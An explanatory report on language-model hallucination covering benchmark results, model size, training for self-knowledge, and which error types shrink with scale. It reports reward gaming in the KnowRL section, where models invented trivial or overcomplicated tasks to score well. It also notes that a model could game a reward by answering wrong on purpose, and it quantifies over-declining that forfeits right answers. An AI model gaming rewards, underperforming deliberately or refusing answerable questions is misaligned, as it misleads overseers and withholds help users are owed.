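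The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) shows a similar change between two generations on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures. The older o1 model had an accuracy of 47% and gave false answers to 16% of the questions, while its successor o3 had an accuracy of 59% and gave false answers to 33%. If all these figures are shares of the whole question set, the hallucination rate as defined here rose from 30% to 80%. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims, both right and wrong. The smaller o4-mini did worse than o3 on both measures, with an accuracy of 36% and false answers to 48% of the questions.

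A few months later, OpenAI released a small model that declined far more often. These are its results on SimpleQA and those of o4-mini, as given in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Hallucination rate | 99% | 33% |

The newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than o4-mini and only two fewer right ones. If a model like o4-mini declined half the questions at random, it would lose about half of its right answers. The newer model must therefore have been fairly good at declining the questions it would have got wrong, unless it could have answered far more questions correctly than o4-mini. It would still score slightly lower than o4-mini on a benchmark that counts only right answers.

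### How AA-Omniscience works

The most detailed public comparison of this behavior is AA-Omniscience, the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues. Its first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous, too easy or tied to the wording of one document. For example, it narrowed a question about a contract law case to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because several cases fitted the original wording. It also deleted a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed.

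The models answer without documents or tools. The prompt instructs them to give only the answer, and to be clear if they don't know or need more context, because that is better than a wrong answer. The net score favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, but the prompt doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, so the models have to choose their own threshold.

Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits ignorance counts as not attempted even if it also suggests two possible answers, one of them right. For software versions, "1.5" is incorrect when the right answer is "1.5.0", so some replies counted as hallucinations are nearly right.

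The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models now score lower. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) had also upgraded the models that grade its tests, which raised scores slightly. Comparisons over time are therefore approximate. There is little sign that developers have trained on the public questions, since Artificial Analysis found that 86 models did about equally well on the public and private ones.

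Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. For a model with few errors, this means that

cost of a wrong answer / gain from a right answer ≈ 0.5 / (1 − accuracy)

At 20% accuracy, a wrong answer lowers the score by 0.625 times as much as a right answer raises it, so by the threshold rule, answering improves the expected score when confidence is above 38%. At 60% accuracy, the threshold is 56%. Kalai and colleagues asked for established benchmarks to penalize guessing, and this index now does, although they also wanted the instructions to state the penalty.

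### What has improved since the launch

When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. By the start of November 2026, the best net score had risen from 5 to 54, on a harder set of questions. The table combines the published accuracies, hallucination rates and net scores to calculate how many questions out of a hundred each model got right and wrong. Rounding means that some rows do not add up exactly:

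| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1, at launch | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 1, at launch | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | Just above 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1, at launch | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1, at launch | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1, in 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
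| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each had the highest accuracy at some point, with GPT-5 sharing first place with Grok 4. Wrong answers fell from 49 to 37 to 22 per hundred questions, mainly because accuracy rose. The models' hallucination rates stayed high, at 81%, 86% and 69%. At GPT-5's rate of 81%, Claude Fable 5.1 would still have given only 26 wrong answers per hundred questions.

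Gemini 4 Carbon improved in a different way. It gives about nine fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.1, but also about 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice unless a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, in which case Claude Fable 5.1 is better.

Hallucination rates can change quickly within a model series. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) cites a rate of 48% for Claude Fable 5. A few months later, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 on the first version of the test, which works out to a rate of 73%. Different graders and settings may explain part of this increase. Still, the newer model was more accurate and apparently declined less often, so users can't assume that an update will make a model more careful.

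### Good judgment or frequent refusals

A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining questions at random, without knowing which ones it would get wrong. Random refusals would leave its ratio of right to wrong answers unchanged. Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 13 right answers for every wrong one, so if it declined at random, it would have to be able to answer about 93% of all the questions correctly. Since the most accurate model answers only 68% correctly, Gemini 4 Carbon must be declining mostly questions that it would get wrong.

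Its discrimination can even be estimated roughly. Suppose that Carbon would get 68 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. By declining, it keeps 59 of the 68 right answers, or 86%, and about 5 of the 32 wrong ones, or 14%. These two shares are one point on the curve that defines the AUROC, and for a normally shaped curve

AUROC ≥ ½ × (1 + share of right answers kept − share of wrong answers kept)

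This gives at least 0.86. If Carbon could get 80 questions right when forced to answer, the minimum would be 0.75. Both are above the roughly 0.7 that Kapikiran and colleagues found for other models, but they used different questions, and some sets of questions are easier to sort than others. The estimate also ignores partly right answers.

Claude 4.5 Haiku was also selective about which questions it declined, but less so. Of its answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 42% were right. If it had declined questions at random, this would mean it could answer about 42% of all questions correctly, slightly more than the most accurate models of the time could.

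The lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1 is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Artificial Analysis does not list Argon among the top three net scores, so its net score is at most 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means Argon answers at most about 48% of the questions correctly, at least ten percentage points below Carbon. Argon gives fewer right answers because it knows less, declines more readily, or both, so its low hallucination rate does not make it the best judge of its own knowledge.

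The hallucination rate means little by itself, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In a late edition of the first version, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate of all, at 1%.

### Size and hallucination rate in open-weight models

Developers publish the sizes of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the effect of size can be compared directly. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters, while hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Some small models, including Nvidia's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano, had better net scores than much larger ones. The large Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were the most accurate open models at the time. But the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a better net score than the larger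 Kimi K2 models because it declined to answer more often.

Later results vary even more. These hallucination rates all come from the first version of the test, some by way of arrowtsx.dev:

| Model | Parameters | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1 billion | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 94% |

The table lists notable cases rather than a fair sample, so it is not good evidence that hallucination rates rise with size. The smallest model is included because it had the lowest rate of all. GLM-5.2 is nearly twice the size of Llama 3.1 but has about half its rate.

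The blog post comparing GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests that training on large amounts of factual text teaches a model to always give an answer. It presents no experiment that separates the effect of the training text from that of post-training, which also differed between the models. To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to apply the same post-training to several sizes of one model and measure how often each declines to answer. Even then, the questions a model could not answer would vary with its size, since the larger models would know some answers that the smaller ones did not.

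The evidence suggests that adding parameters reliably increases a model's knowledge without reliably making it decline to answer when it still does not know.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can give a model a better confidence signal or teach it to act on the signal it has. The simplest approach to the first is to make honesty about confidence part of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called RLCR in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

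reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. With p = 0.6, stating a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1 earns only 0.2. The best possible average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model has no reason to give a worse answer just to be sure that it is wrong.

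On questions that required combining several passages, some of which the researchers had removed, the expected calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR, with about the same accuracy. This is a large improvement, but the test was not closed-book, and better calibration does not guarantee that the model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. The model also does not decline by itself, so someone still has to decide what to do with an answer that has a confidence of 0.4.

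*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes a method that trains discrimination more directly. The researchers make many copies of a model, add small random changes to the parameters of each, and test every copy with two separate prompts. One asks a factual question, and the other asks whether the model knows the answer. They then shift the original model toward the copies with the highest rewards and repeat the process. The rewards are:

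| | Says that it knows | Says that it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Answers incorrectly | 0 | 1 |

Without the extra point for a right answer, the score would depend only on whether the two replies match, and a model could earn full marks by deliberately answering incorrectly and claiming ignorance every time.

Besides improving discrimination, the training changed how the models used "I don't know", although the researchers had not trained them to say it. When a prompt allowed this reply, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model chose appropriately between answering and declining on 78% of questions, up from 60% before the training. However, the trained model gave about a fifth fewer right answers when it could decline, getting 41% of questions right compared with 51% when it had to answer. The 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller drop, from 61% to 57%.

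### What caution costs a strong model

Declining can forfeit even more correct answers when a model is usually right. The same researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 trivia questions and, separately, whether it knew the answers. It answered 93% of the questions correctly. It said it did not know the answers to 18% of them, but it got 82% of those right when asked the questions themselves.

Suppose the model had declined every question to which it said it did not know the answer:

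| Out of 100 questions | Answers everything | Declines when it says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 93 | 79 |
| Wrong | 7 | 4 |
| Declined | 0 | 18 |

Declining would have avoided about three errors but lost about 15 right answers. It would be worthwhile only if an error did at least four or five times as much harm as a right answer did good. Yet the model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones as well as any closed model the researchers measured. When errors are rare, even a moderately good signal flags many more right answers than wrong ones.

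Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite tendency, claiming to know the answers to 96% of the questions and getting 93% right. Its claims matched the outcome 91% of the time, compared with 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it could have matched the outcome 93% of the time by always claiming to know. On a measure of how well the claims separate right answers from wrong ones, which removes the advantage of high accuracy and is 0 at chance, Gemini scored 0.68 and Claude 0.95.

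### Rewarding agreement with oneself

In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) tried to improve a model's self-knowledge without using correct answers. The model generates tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each one eight times. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority, so if six of the eight call a task feasible, the reward is 0.75.

After 25 to 30 rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's judgments of its own tasks were consistent 43% of the time, up from 34%. Kale and Dhami describe this gain of just under ten percentage points as 28%, which is relative to the starting value. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by about nine points. On SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, rose by about seven points for Llama and six for Qwen.

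The reward measures only consistency, so a model that always insists it can do something it cannot do gets full marks. The models also gamed the reward by inventing very simple or overly complicated tasks, which Kale and Dhami had to filter out. The results on SelfAware show that the training did more than make the models more consistent. But recognizing that a question has no answer is different from recognizing that one has forgotten or never learned the answer. Kale and Dhami also did not measure how many correct factual answers the models lost.

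### When a model's knowledge changes

Developers keep updating models, so a confidence signal is more useful if it adapts to new knowledge. A signal might instead depend on how difficult a question looks, which stays the same when the model learns the answer. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested this with versions of open models saved at different points in pretraining, and separately examined questions that one version answered correctly and another incorrectly. On these questions, a signal that tracks only difficulty gives both versions the same confidence and does no better than chance.

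These are the AUROC values for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on TriviaQA:

| Source of the confidence | All questions | Questions that only one version got right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer in an earlier version, reused unchanged | 0.846 | 0.500 |
| Add-on trained on earlier versions to state a confidence | 0.860 | 0.688 |
| Probability of the answer in the current version | 0.903 | 0.808 |
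| The same add-on, trained on the later versions | 0.898 | 0.827 |

The first row shows that an overall score can be misleading. Confidence values from an old version still predict a new version's errors well because both versions have learned mostly the same facts, but these values contain no information about what the model has learned or forgotten since.

In the larger model, the add-on trained on earlier versions adapted only partly. On the questions whose result changed, it did worse than a rule that always trusts the later version (AUROC 0.712), though it beat this rule in the two smaller models. Training one add-on on several versions at once usually helped. The probability of the current answer adapted better than the add-on in the larger model, presumably because it comes directly from the current parameters and involves no learned shortcuts.

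The experiment suggests that developers should recheck a released assistant's refusals after each update, though it used base models and so does not show how well those refusals would hold up. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* reports a more encouraging result. The researchers first taught a small Qwen model invented facts, then trained its self-knowledge on real trivia. Its discrimination on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, on the scale where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95. But the model learned these facts before the self-knowledge training, so the result doesn't show that the ability would extend to facts learned later.

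### Deciding when to search

An assistant with a search tool has a third option besides answering and declining. Suppose it answers correctly from memory with probability p and after a search with probability r. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points, and a search costs c points in time and money. Searching is then better than answering from memory when

p < r − c / (1 + k)

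With r = 0.95, k = 3 and c = 0.2, the assistant should search whenever its confidence is below 0.90. With the same penalty but no search tool, the threshold rule is to decline below 0.75. So an assistant that can search should answer from memory less often than one that can only decline. It still needs to be able to tell likely right answers from likely wrong ones, because if its confidence were the same for every question, it would either always search or never search.

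Jackson and colleagues note that models that misjudge what they know may search when they don't need to and fail to search when they do. For example, an assistant that is confident in a false date may not look it up, even if a search would find the right one. They suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know relatively little but often decline to answer, may suit systems that pass difficult questions on to other tools.

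A model that can search still needs stored knowledge to choose the right query. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly meant the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that hasn't learned the term may correctly recognize that it needs to search, but then search for "Multi Client Persistence".

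## Errors that shrink slowly, stay or grow as models get larger

Larger models make fewer errors of nearly every kind described below, but some kinds decline much more slowly. Even very large models often treat a nonexistent software package as real if its name is plausible, and they still get details wrong about subjects they recognize. Among early models, larger ones repeated popular falsehoods more often, but this doesn't seem to be true of later models. Accuracy also declines over the course of a long answer, and the evidence that it declines more steeply in larger models depends mostly on how one measures the decline.

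### Requests for things that do not exist

A programmer may ask for help with a software package that nobody has ever published. The right response is to say so, but many models write instructions for it instead. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests, nearly all of them impossible to fulfil as worded, and gave them to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Most of the requests fall into two groups:

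- Theoretical impossibilities conflict with a theorem or with themselves. For example, one asks for code that counts exactly how many different items appear in a stream of data, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are.
- Invented entities are plausible names for packages, commands and the like. One request asks for help with dotenv-vault-lite, supposedly a JavaScript package that loads settings from a file.

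Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses, using a note that explained why each request was impossible. It agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample of 138 responses. A response counts as a hallucination if it contains the baseless code, even if the model first warns that the package may not exist. These are the shares of all requests that led to a hallucination:

| Size of the models | Number of models | Theoretical impossibilities | Invented entities | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
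|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 to 671 billion | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The last drop in the column for invented entities comes almost entirely from one model, MiniMax-M3 (428 billion parameters), which failed on 31% of these requests. The other four large models failed on an average of about 69%, hardly better than the middle group. On JavaScript and Rust packages they failed on about 94%, slightly worse than the middle group. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, wrote code for all 22 of those packages.

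Long thinking may be what helps MiniMax-M3, but on 28 of 361 prompts, including some that had a solution, the model used up its limit of 16,384 tokens without giving an answer. Thinking alone is also not enough to prevent hallucinations. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that thinks before answering hallucinated on 68% of the 270 requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the same size but doesn't think first, hallucinated on 37%.

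The table does not isolate size. The smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the largest from 2025 and 2026, and Dasu and colleagues rounded the parameters to 4 bits in every model up to 32 billion parameters. The two gpt-oss models, with 21 billion and 117 billion parameters, are easier to compare because they share a training recipe, although their rounding also differs. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but about as often on invented entities (80% against 79%). Size may matter more among smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder hallucinated on 69% of the 270 requests, and the 32-billion-parameter version on 37%.

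Larger models probably improve more on theoretical impossibilities because textbooks and forum answers explain why no program can do certain things, so a model can learn this like any other common fact. But almost no text states that the package dotenv-vault-lite does not exist. To reject the name, a model has to infer from the package's absence in its training data that it is probably not real. That inference is only safe if the model recalls obscure packages reliably, and even then it fails for packages published after training. A name made of familiar parts might also activate the features for known entities that Ferrando and colleagues found.

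Two other results fit this explanation. Models accepted misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time, presumably because a misspelling breaks a pattern they have learned. They accepted invented names 94% of the time for JavaScript packages, 63% for Python packages and 33% for Java libraries. The rate may be highest for JavaScript because it has so many small packages that an unfamiliar name gives little cause for suspicion.

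In most of these requests the user supplies the false name, so the test mainly measures whether a model accepts a false premise. Models rarely invent such things unprompted. On 91 similar requests that had a solution, the smallest models hallucinated in about 11% of responses and the largest in about 3%. Dasu and colleagues also found that models hallucinated more often when a request was presented as a task for internal documentation (64%) than when the user said they were learning the language (43%).

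Accepting a false name can be dangerous, because an attacker can publish malicious code under it, which anyone who follows the model's instructions then installs. The models expressed no doubt in two thirds of the hallucinations. The three models that hallucinated least added a caveat to 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two that hallucinated most. Even the models that hallucinated least sometimes pointed out the problem and still wrote the code.

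Ravichander and colleagues (2025) found that larger models generally hallucinate less when a task calls for an answer, but not necessarily when it calls for a refusal, according to a summary in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026).

### Details of familiar subjects

A model may know who someone is and still get their birthplace wrong. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, tried to measure these errors separately. They picked random subjects from Wikidata and asked 25 models to describe each one in about 200 words, including three specified details. For the actor Robin Williams, the details might be his occupation, his place of birth and his children. They graded each answer in two steps:

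1. A program compared the answer with a description of the subject, by overall meaning and by shared words. If the two were too different, the model had described the wrong thing.
2. If the answer passed, language models checked the three details against Wikidata. A missing detail counted as wrong.

Errors about the subject fell much more with size than errors about details:

| Models | Described the wrong thing | Got a detail wrong |
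|---|---|---|
| Five open models, 8 to 32 billion | 55% | 52% |
| Large closed models | 12% | 27% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 50% | 52% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 23% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 11% | 27% |

The first column leaves out questions the model declined. The second covers only answers that passed the first check. The pattern also appears within the gpt-oss and Llama families, so it does not come only from comparing different developers.

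However, the second column understates how much larger models improve on details, because they pass the first check on more subjects, including more obscure ones. Suppose that a small model recognizes 45 of 100 subjects, and a large one recognizes the same 45 and another 43. If the large model gets 40% of the details wrong for the extra 43, then its overall rate of 27% means that it gets about 15% wrong for the 45 that both recognize. For those 45, its error rate on details would be about 72% lower than the small model's, which is close to the 78% drop in errors about the subject itself.

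The 40% is an assumption, and Robertson and colleagues do not compare models on the same subjects. Their data therefore show that the errors of large models are mostly about details, but do not show that size helps less with details of a given subject. Li's finding that models get the names of prominent places right far more often than their founding years gives some independent support for the claim that size helps less with details. The likely reason is that few texts about a place mention its founding year, just as few texts about an actor mention the actor's children.

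The remaining errors are also harder to notice. The share of answers with at least two of the three details wrong fell from 53% in the small models to 19% in the large ones, but about 40% of the large models' answers had exactly one wrong detail. A reader who checks one of the three details in such an answer will miss the error two times out of three.

Grading errors add some uncertainty. The program that checked the subject matched human judgment only 79% of the time, and the check on details matched it 88% of the time.

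### Widely repeated falsehoods

Some false statements are very common in the training text. TruthfulQA, a question set that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, asks about subjects on which many people hold false beliefs. According to Chakrabarti's summary in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), larger models of that time scored lower on it because they imitated human misconceptions. When larger models do worse on a task, researchers call it inverse scaling.

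This result is expected from training on common text, because a model learns a statement more easily the more often it appears, whether or not it is true. Suppose that 70% of the passages about the myth that people use only 10% of their brains repeat it and 30% correct it. A small model that has learned neither version may give the myth a probability of 10% and spread most of the rest over vague or irrelevant text. A large base model that predicts the training text well will give the myth a probability of 70%, seven times as high, even though it has also learned the correction.

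Kalai and Vempala's minimum error rate comes from facts that appear too rarely in the training data. Popular myths are a different problem because they appear so often, and training on more copies of the same text would only make a model more likely to repeat them.

But a larger model can also learn where the myth and the correction tend to appear. A medical reference work is more likely to contain the correction, and a joke collection is more likely to contain the myth. Post-training can then teach the model to answer like the reference work, which doesn't help a small model that never learned the correction. A larger base model could therefore be less truthful than a smaller one but become a more truthful assistant after post-training.

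Later results fit this account. When Shen gave post-trained models TruthfulQA as multiple-choice questions, the smallest did about as well as random guessing, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 got 78.5% right. But this is weak evidence about the cause. Choosing from a list is easier than answering freely, and the questions had been public for years, so some models may have seen them in training.

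### Errors over the course of a long answer

When a model writes a biography, which may contain dozens of facts, the later ones are more often wrong. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists three possible reasons. An early error may lead to others, the growing text may make it harder for the model to stay accurate, or the model may run out of facts it can reliably recall and move on to ones it recalls less reliably.

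Chakrabarti measured this decline in 11 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3 families. They answered questions from three collections without thinking. For two of the collections, a Claude model with web search split each answer into separate claims and checked whether it could find support for each one. Chakrabarti then gave every claim a position from 0 (the start of the answer) to 1 (the end) and fitted the formula

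log-odds that a claim is supported = β₀ + β₁ × position + u

The odds are the probability that a claim has support divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are their logarithm. β₀ describes the start of an answer and β₁ the change by its end. The last term, u, differs from answer to answer and allows for some topics being harder than others. From this, Chakrabarti calculates

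decline = (error rate at the end − error rate at the start) / error rate at the start

In the most extreme case, this decline was 39 times as large in a bigger model as in a smaller one. The paper is therefore titled *Reliability Scales Inversely*. But the formula divides by the initial error rate, which falls as models grow, so the measured decline can be larger in bigger models even if nothing else changes. For example, if the odds of an error triple over the course of every answer, a model that starts with a 60% error rate ends at 82%, which the formula counts as a 36% decline. A model that starts at 10% ends at 25%, which it counts as a 150% decline.

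The figure of 39, which comes from biographies, shows the problem. The decline was 5.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 230% in the 32-billion version. But the smaller model began with errors in 90% of its claims, so its error rate could rise by at most 11% of that value.

The same data allow other comparisons. The table shows the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a collection of questions on many topics. The third column is approximate because it combines values from two slightly different fits, and the last is calculated from β₁:

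| Parameters | Errors at the start | Errors at the end | Decline by Chakrabarti's formula | Odds of an error at the end, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 72% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 57% | 49% | 2.1 times |
| 4 billion | 27% | 49% | 87% | 2.7 times |
| 8 billion | 21% | 42% | 97% | 2.7 times |
| 14 billion | 19% | 34% | 82% | 2.2 times |
| 32 billion | 11% | 28% | 153% | 3.1 times |

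Larger models are more accurate at both the start and the end of an answer. Accuracy falls most between the two in the 4-billion-parameter model, by about 23 percentage points, compared with about 17 in the largest model. Measured in odds, the decline gets steeper up to 4 billion parameters but then shows no steady trend. The biographies show a similar pattern. Whether larger models look worse depends on the denominator, as it does for the commitment failures that Yeom and colleagues counted.

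Longer answers explain little of this. The smallest Qwen3 model made 4.5 claims per biography and the 4-billion-parameter one made 7.3, so the larger model's error rate had more claims over which to rise. But it also rose faster, by about 4 percentage points per claim instead of 1. Above 4 billion parameters, the number of claims stayed between 7 and 8, so length cannot explain much there either.

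Larger models may also make more ambitious claims, and this explanation is harder to rule out. A model that has learned the main facts of someone's life may state them first and then move on to obscure details, while a model that has learned almost none of them is wrong from the first sentence. The larger model's accuracy would then fall more steeply over the answer, even if no early error caused a later one. A direct test would be to ask the model about the later claims in separate questions and check whether it does better on them than in the long answer.

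Chakrabarti argues that errors cause further errors, and that this effect is stronger in larger models. In answers that mixed right and wrong claims, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was wrong 74% of the time after a supported claim and 80% of the time after an unsupported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and 50%. The ratio between the two rates rises from 1.1 to 1.7, but partly because both rates fall. The odds ratio rises from 1.4 at 0.6 billion parameters to 2.3 at 1.7 billion, but is only about 2.4 at 8 billion. Errors could also cluster without causing one another, because neighboring claims tend to concern the same part of a subject, and a model that lacks one fact will often lack the next.

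An experiment by Chakrabarti gives better evidence that errors affect the rest of an answer. While a model generated an answer, a larger model of the same family calculated its own probabilities for the next token. Where the two models' probabilities differed greatly, Chakrabarti made the smaller model less likely to choose tokens for which the difference was unusually large or small. In six models, this reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74% without making the answers noticeably shorter.

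So the words a model chooses partway through an answer affect the accuracy of the rest. But the method uses the larger model's knowledge, and the figures come from the best of several settings. The reduction also showed no steady trend across the three Qwen3 models tested, so the experiment does not establish that errors spread more easily in larger models.

### Conversations on specialist subjects

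With web search, language models can answer almost all short factual questions correctly. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with thinking and web search got 95.1% of SimpleQA questions right. They built HalluHard to test longer and more specialized conversations. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions based on the conversation so far.

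Except in programming, the model has to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge splits the answers into claims, looks up the sources, and reads their full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source does not exist, is wrongly described, or does not support the claim. For instance, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but said that the test covers knowledge that changes over time, although its questions were chosen to have stable answers.

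About 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims were hallucinations without web search, and about 30% were with it. The rate for GPT-5.2 with thinking and search was also about 30%. By contrast, in earlier tests on LongFact, whose questions cover well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models had an error rate of only about 1% even without search.

Much of this difference comes from what the tests count. HalluHard counts a true statement with the wrong source as a hallucination, so a 60% rate does not mean that most of what the model wrote was false. The subjects are also more obscure. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. The judge also makes mistakes, although it agreed with two human readers on 97% of its decisions about whether a source was correct and 88% of its decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The two readers agreed with each other about as often.

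Search helps a model find a source, but the model must still report the source's contents correctly. Fan and colleagues found that even the strongest models they tested had difficulty with this. Turning on thinking reduced hallucinations, but more thinking did not necessarily reduce them further.

Hallucinations also became more common later in a conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to early errors that carry over into later answers, but follow-up questions may ask for more specific and less well-known facts, which could contribute too. They report that a model's capability affects how often it hallucinates, but they compare models from different developers, so they cannot isolate the effect of size.

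### Invented references

References to nonexistent papers were among the best-known errors of early chatbots, but they have become rare in the newest models. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the references were fake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, including this one, using 20 models from eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, although some other recent models still did.

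Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" if the trend across models leaves no more than a fifth of the original effect by September 2026. They classify invented references and 21 other findings as expired, but invented package names, errors in specialist fields and the reversal curse as only "weakened". The result for package names agrees with that of Dasu and colleagues, who found that large models still accept most invented ones.

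Studies that still find many false references differ in both models and prompts. Smith and colleagues asked for a fixed number of references even on very narrow topics, whereas a model writing a short literature review can cite just the works it recalls well. HalluHard tested models older than the newest ones in Queen and Zou's study, and it also counted real references as errors when they did not support the claim.

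Newer models also differ from older ones in training data and post-training, and may be more likely to leave a reference out, so a trend over release dates does not show that size caused the improvement. Smith and colleagues' comparisons within model families are better evidence that larger models invent fewer references.

The table brings these kinds of error together. "Strong" means that the direction holds across several model families or independent studies.

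| Kind of error | What happens in larger models | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for theoretical impossibilities | Falls from 84% to 32% | Moderate, because the larger models are also newer |
| Accepting invented packages and other names | Falls from 88% to 61%, with little change above 14 billion parameters except in one model | Moderate, with no improvement between the two gpt-oss models |
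| Describing the wrong subject | Falls from 55% to 12% | Strong, with the same direction within two families |
| Wrong details about a recognized subject | Falls from 52% to 27% | Strong for the fall, weak for its being slower on the same subjects |
| Repeating popular falsehoods | Rose in early models, seems to fall in later ones | Weak, because the test formats and training differ |
| Errors at the start of a long answer | Falls | Strong, across three families |
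| Errors at the end of a long answer | Falls, but remains well above the rate at the start | Moderate, because the rates are calculated from a fitted curve |
| Steepness of the decline within a long answer | Grows relative to the starting error rate, with no steady trend in the odds above 4 billion parameters | Weak for growth with size |
| Unsupported claims in specialist conversations | Still about 30% with search in strong models of early 2026 | No comparison that isolates size |
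| Invented references | Falls, and is rare in the newest models except on narrow topics | Strong for the fall, moderate for size as a cause |
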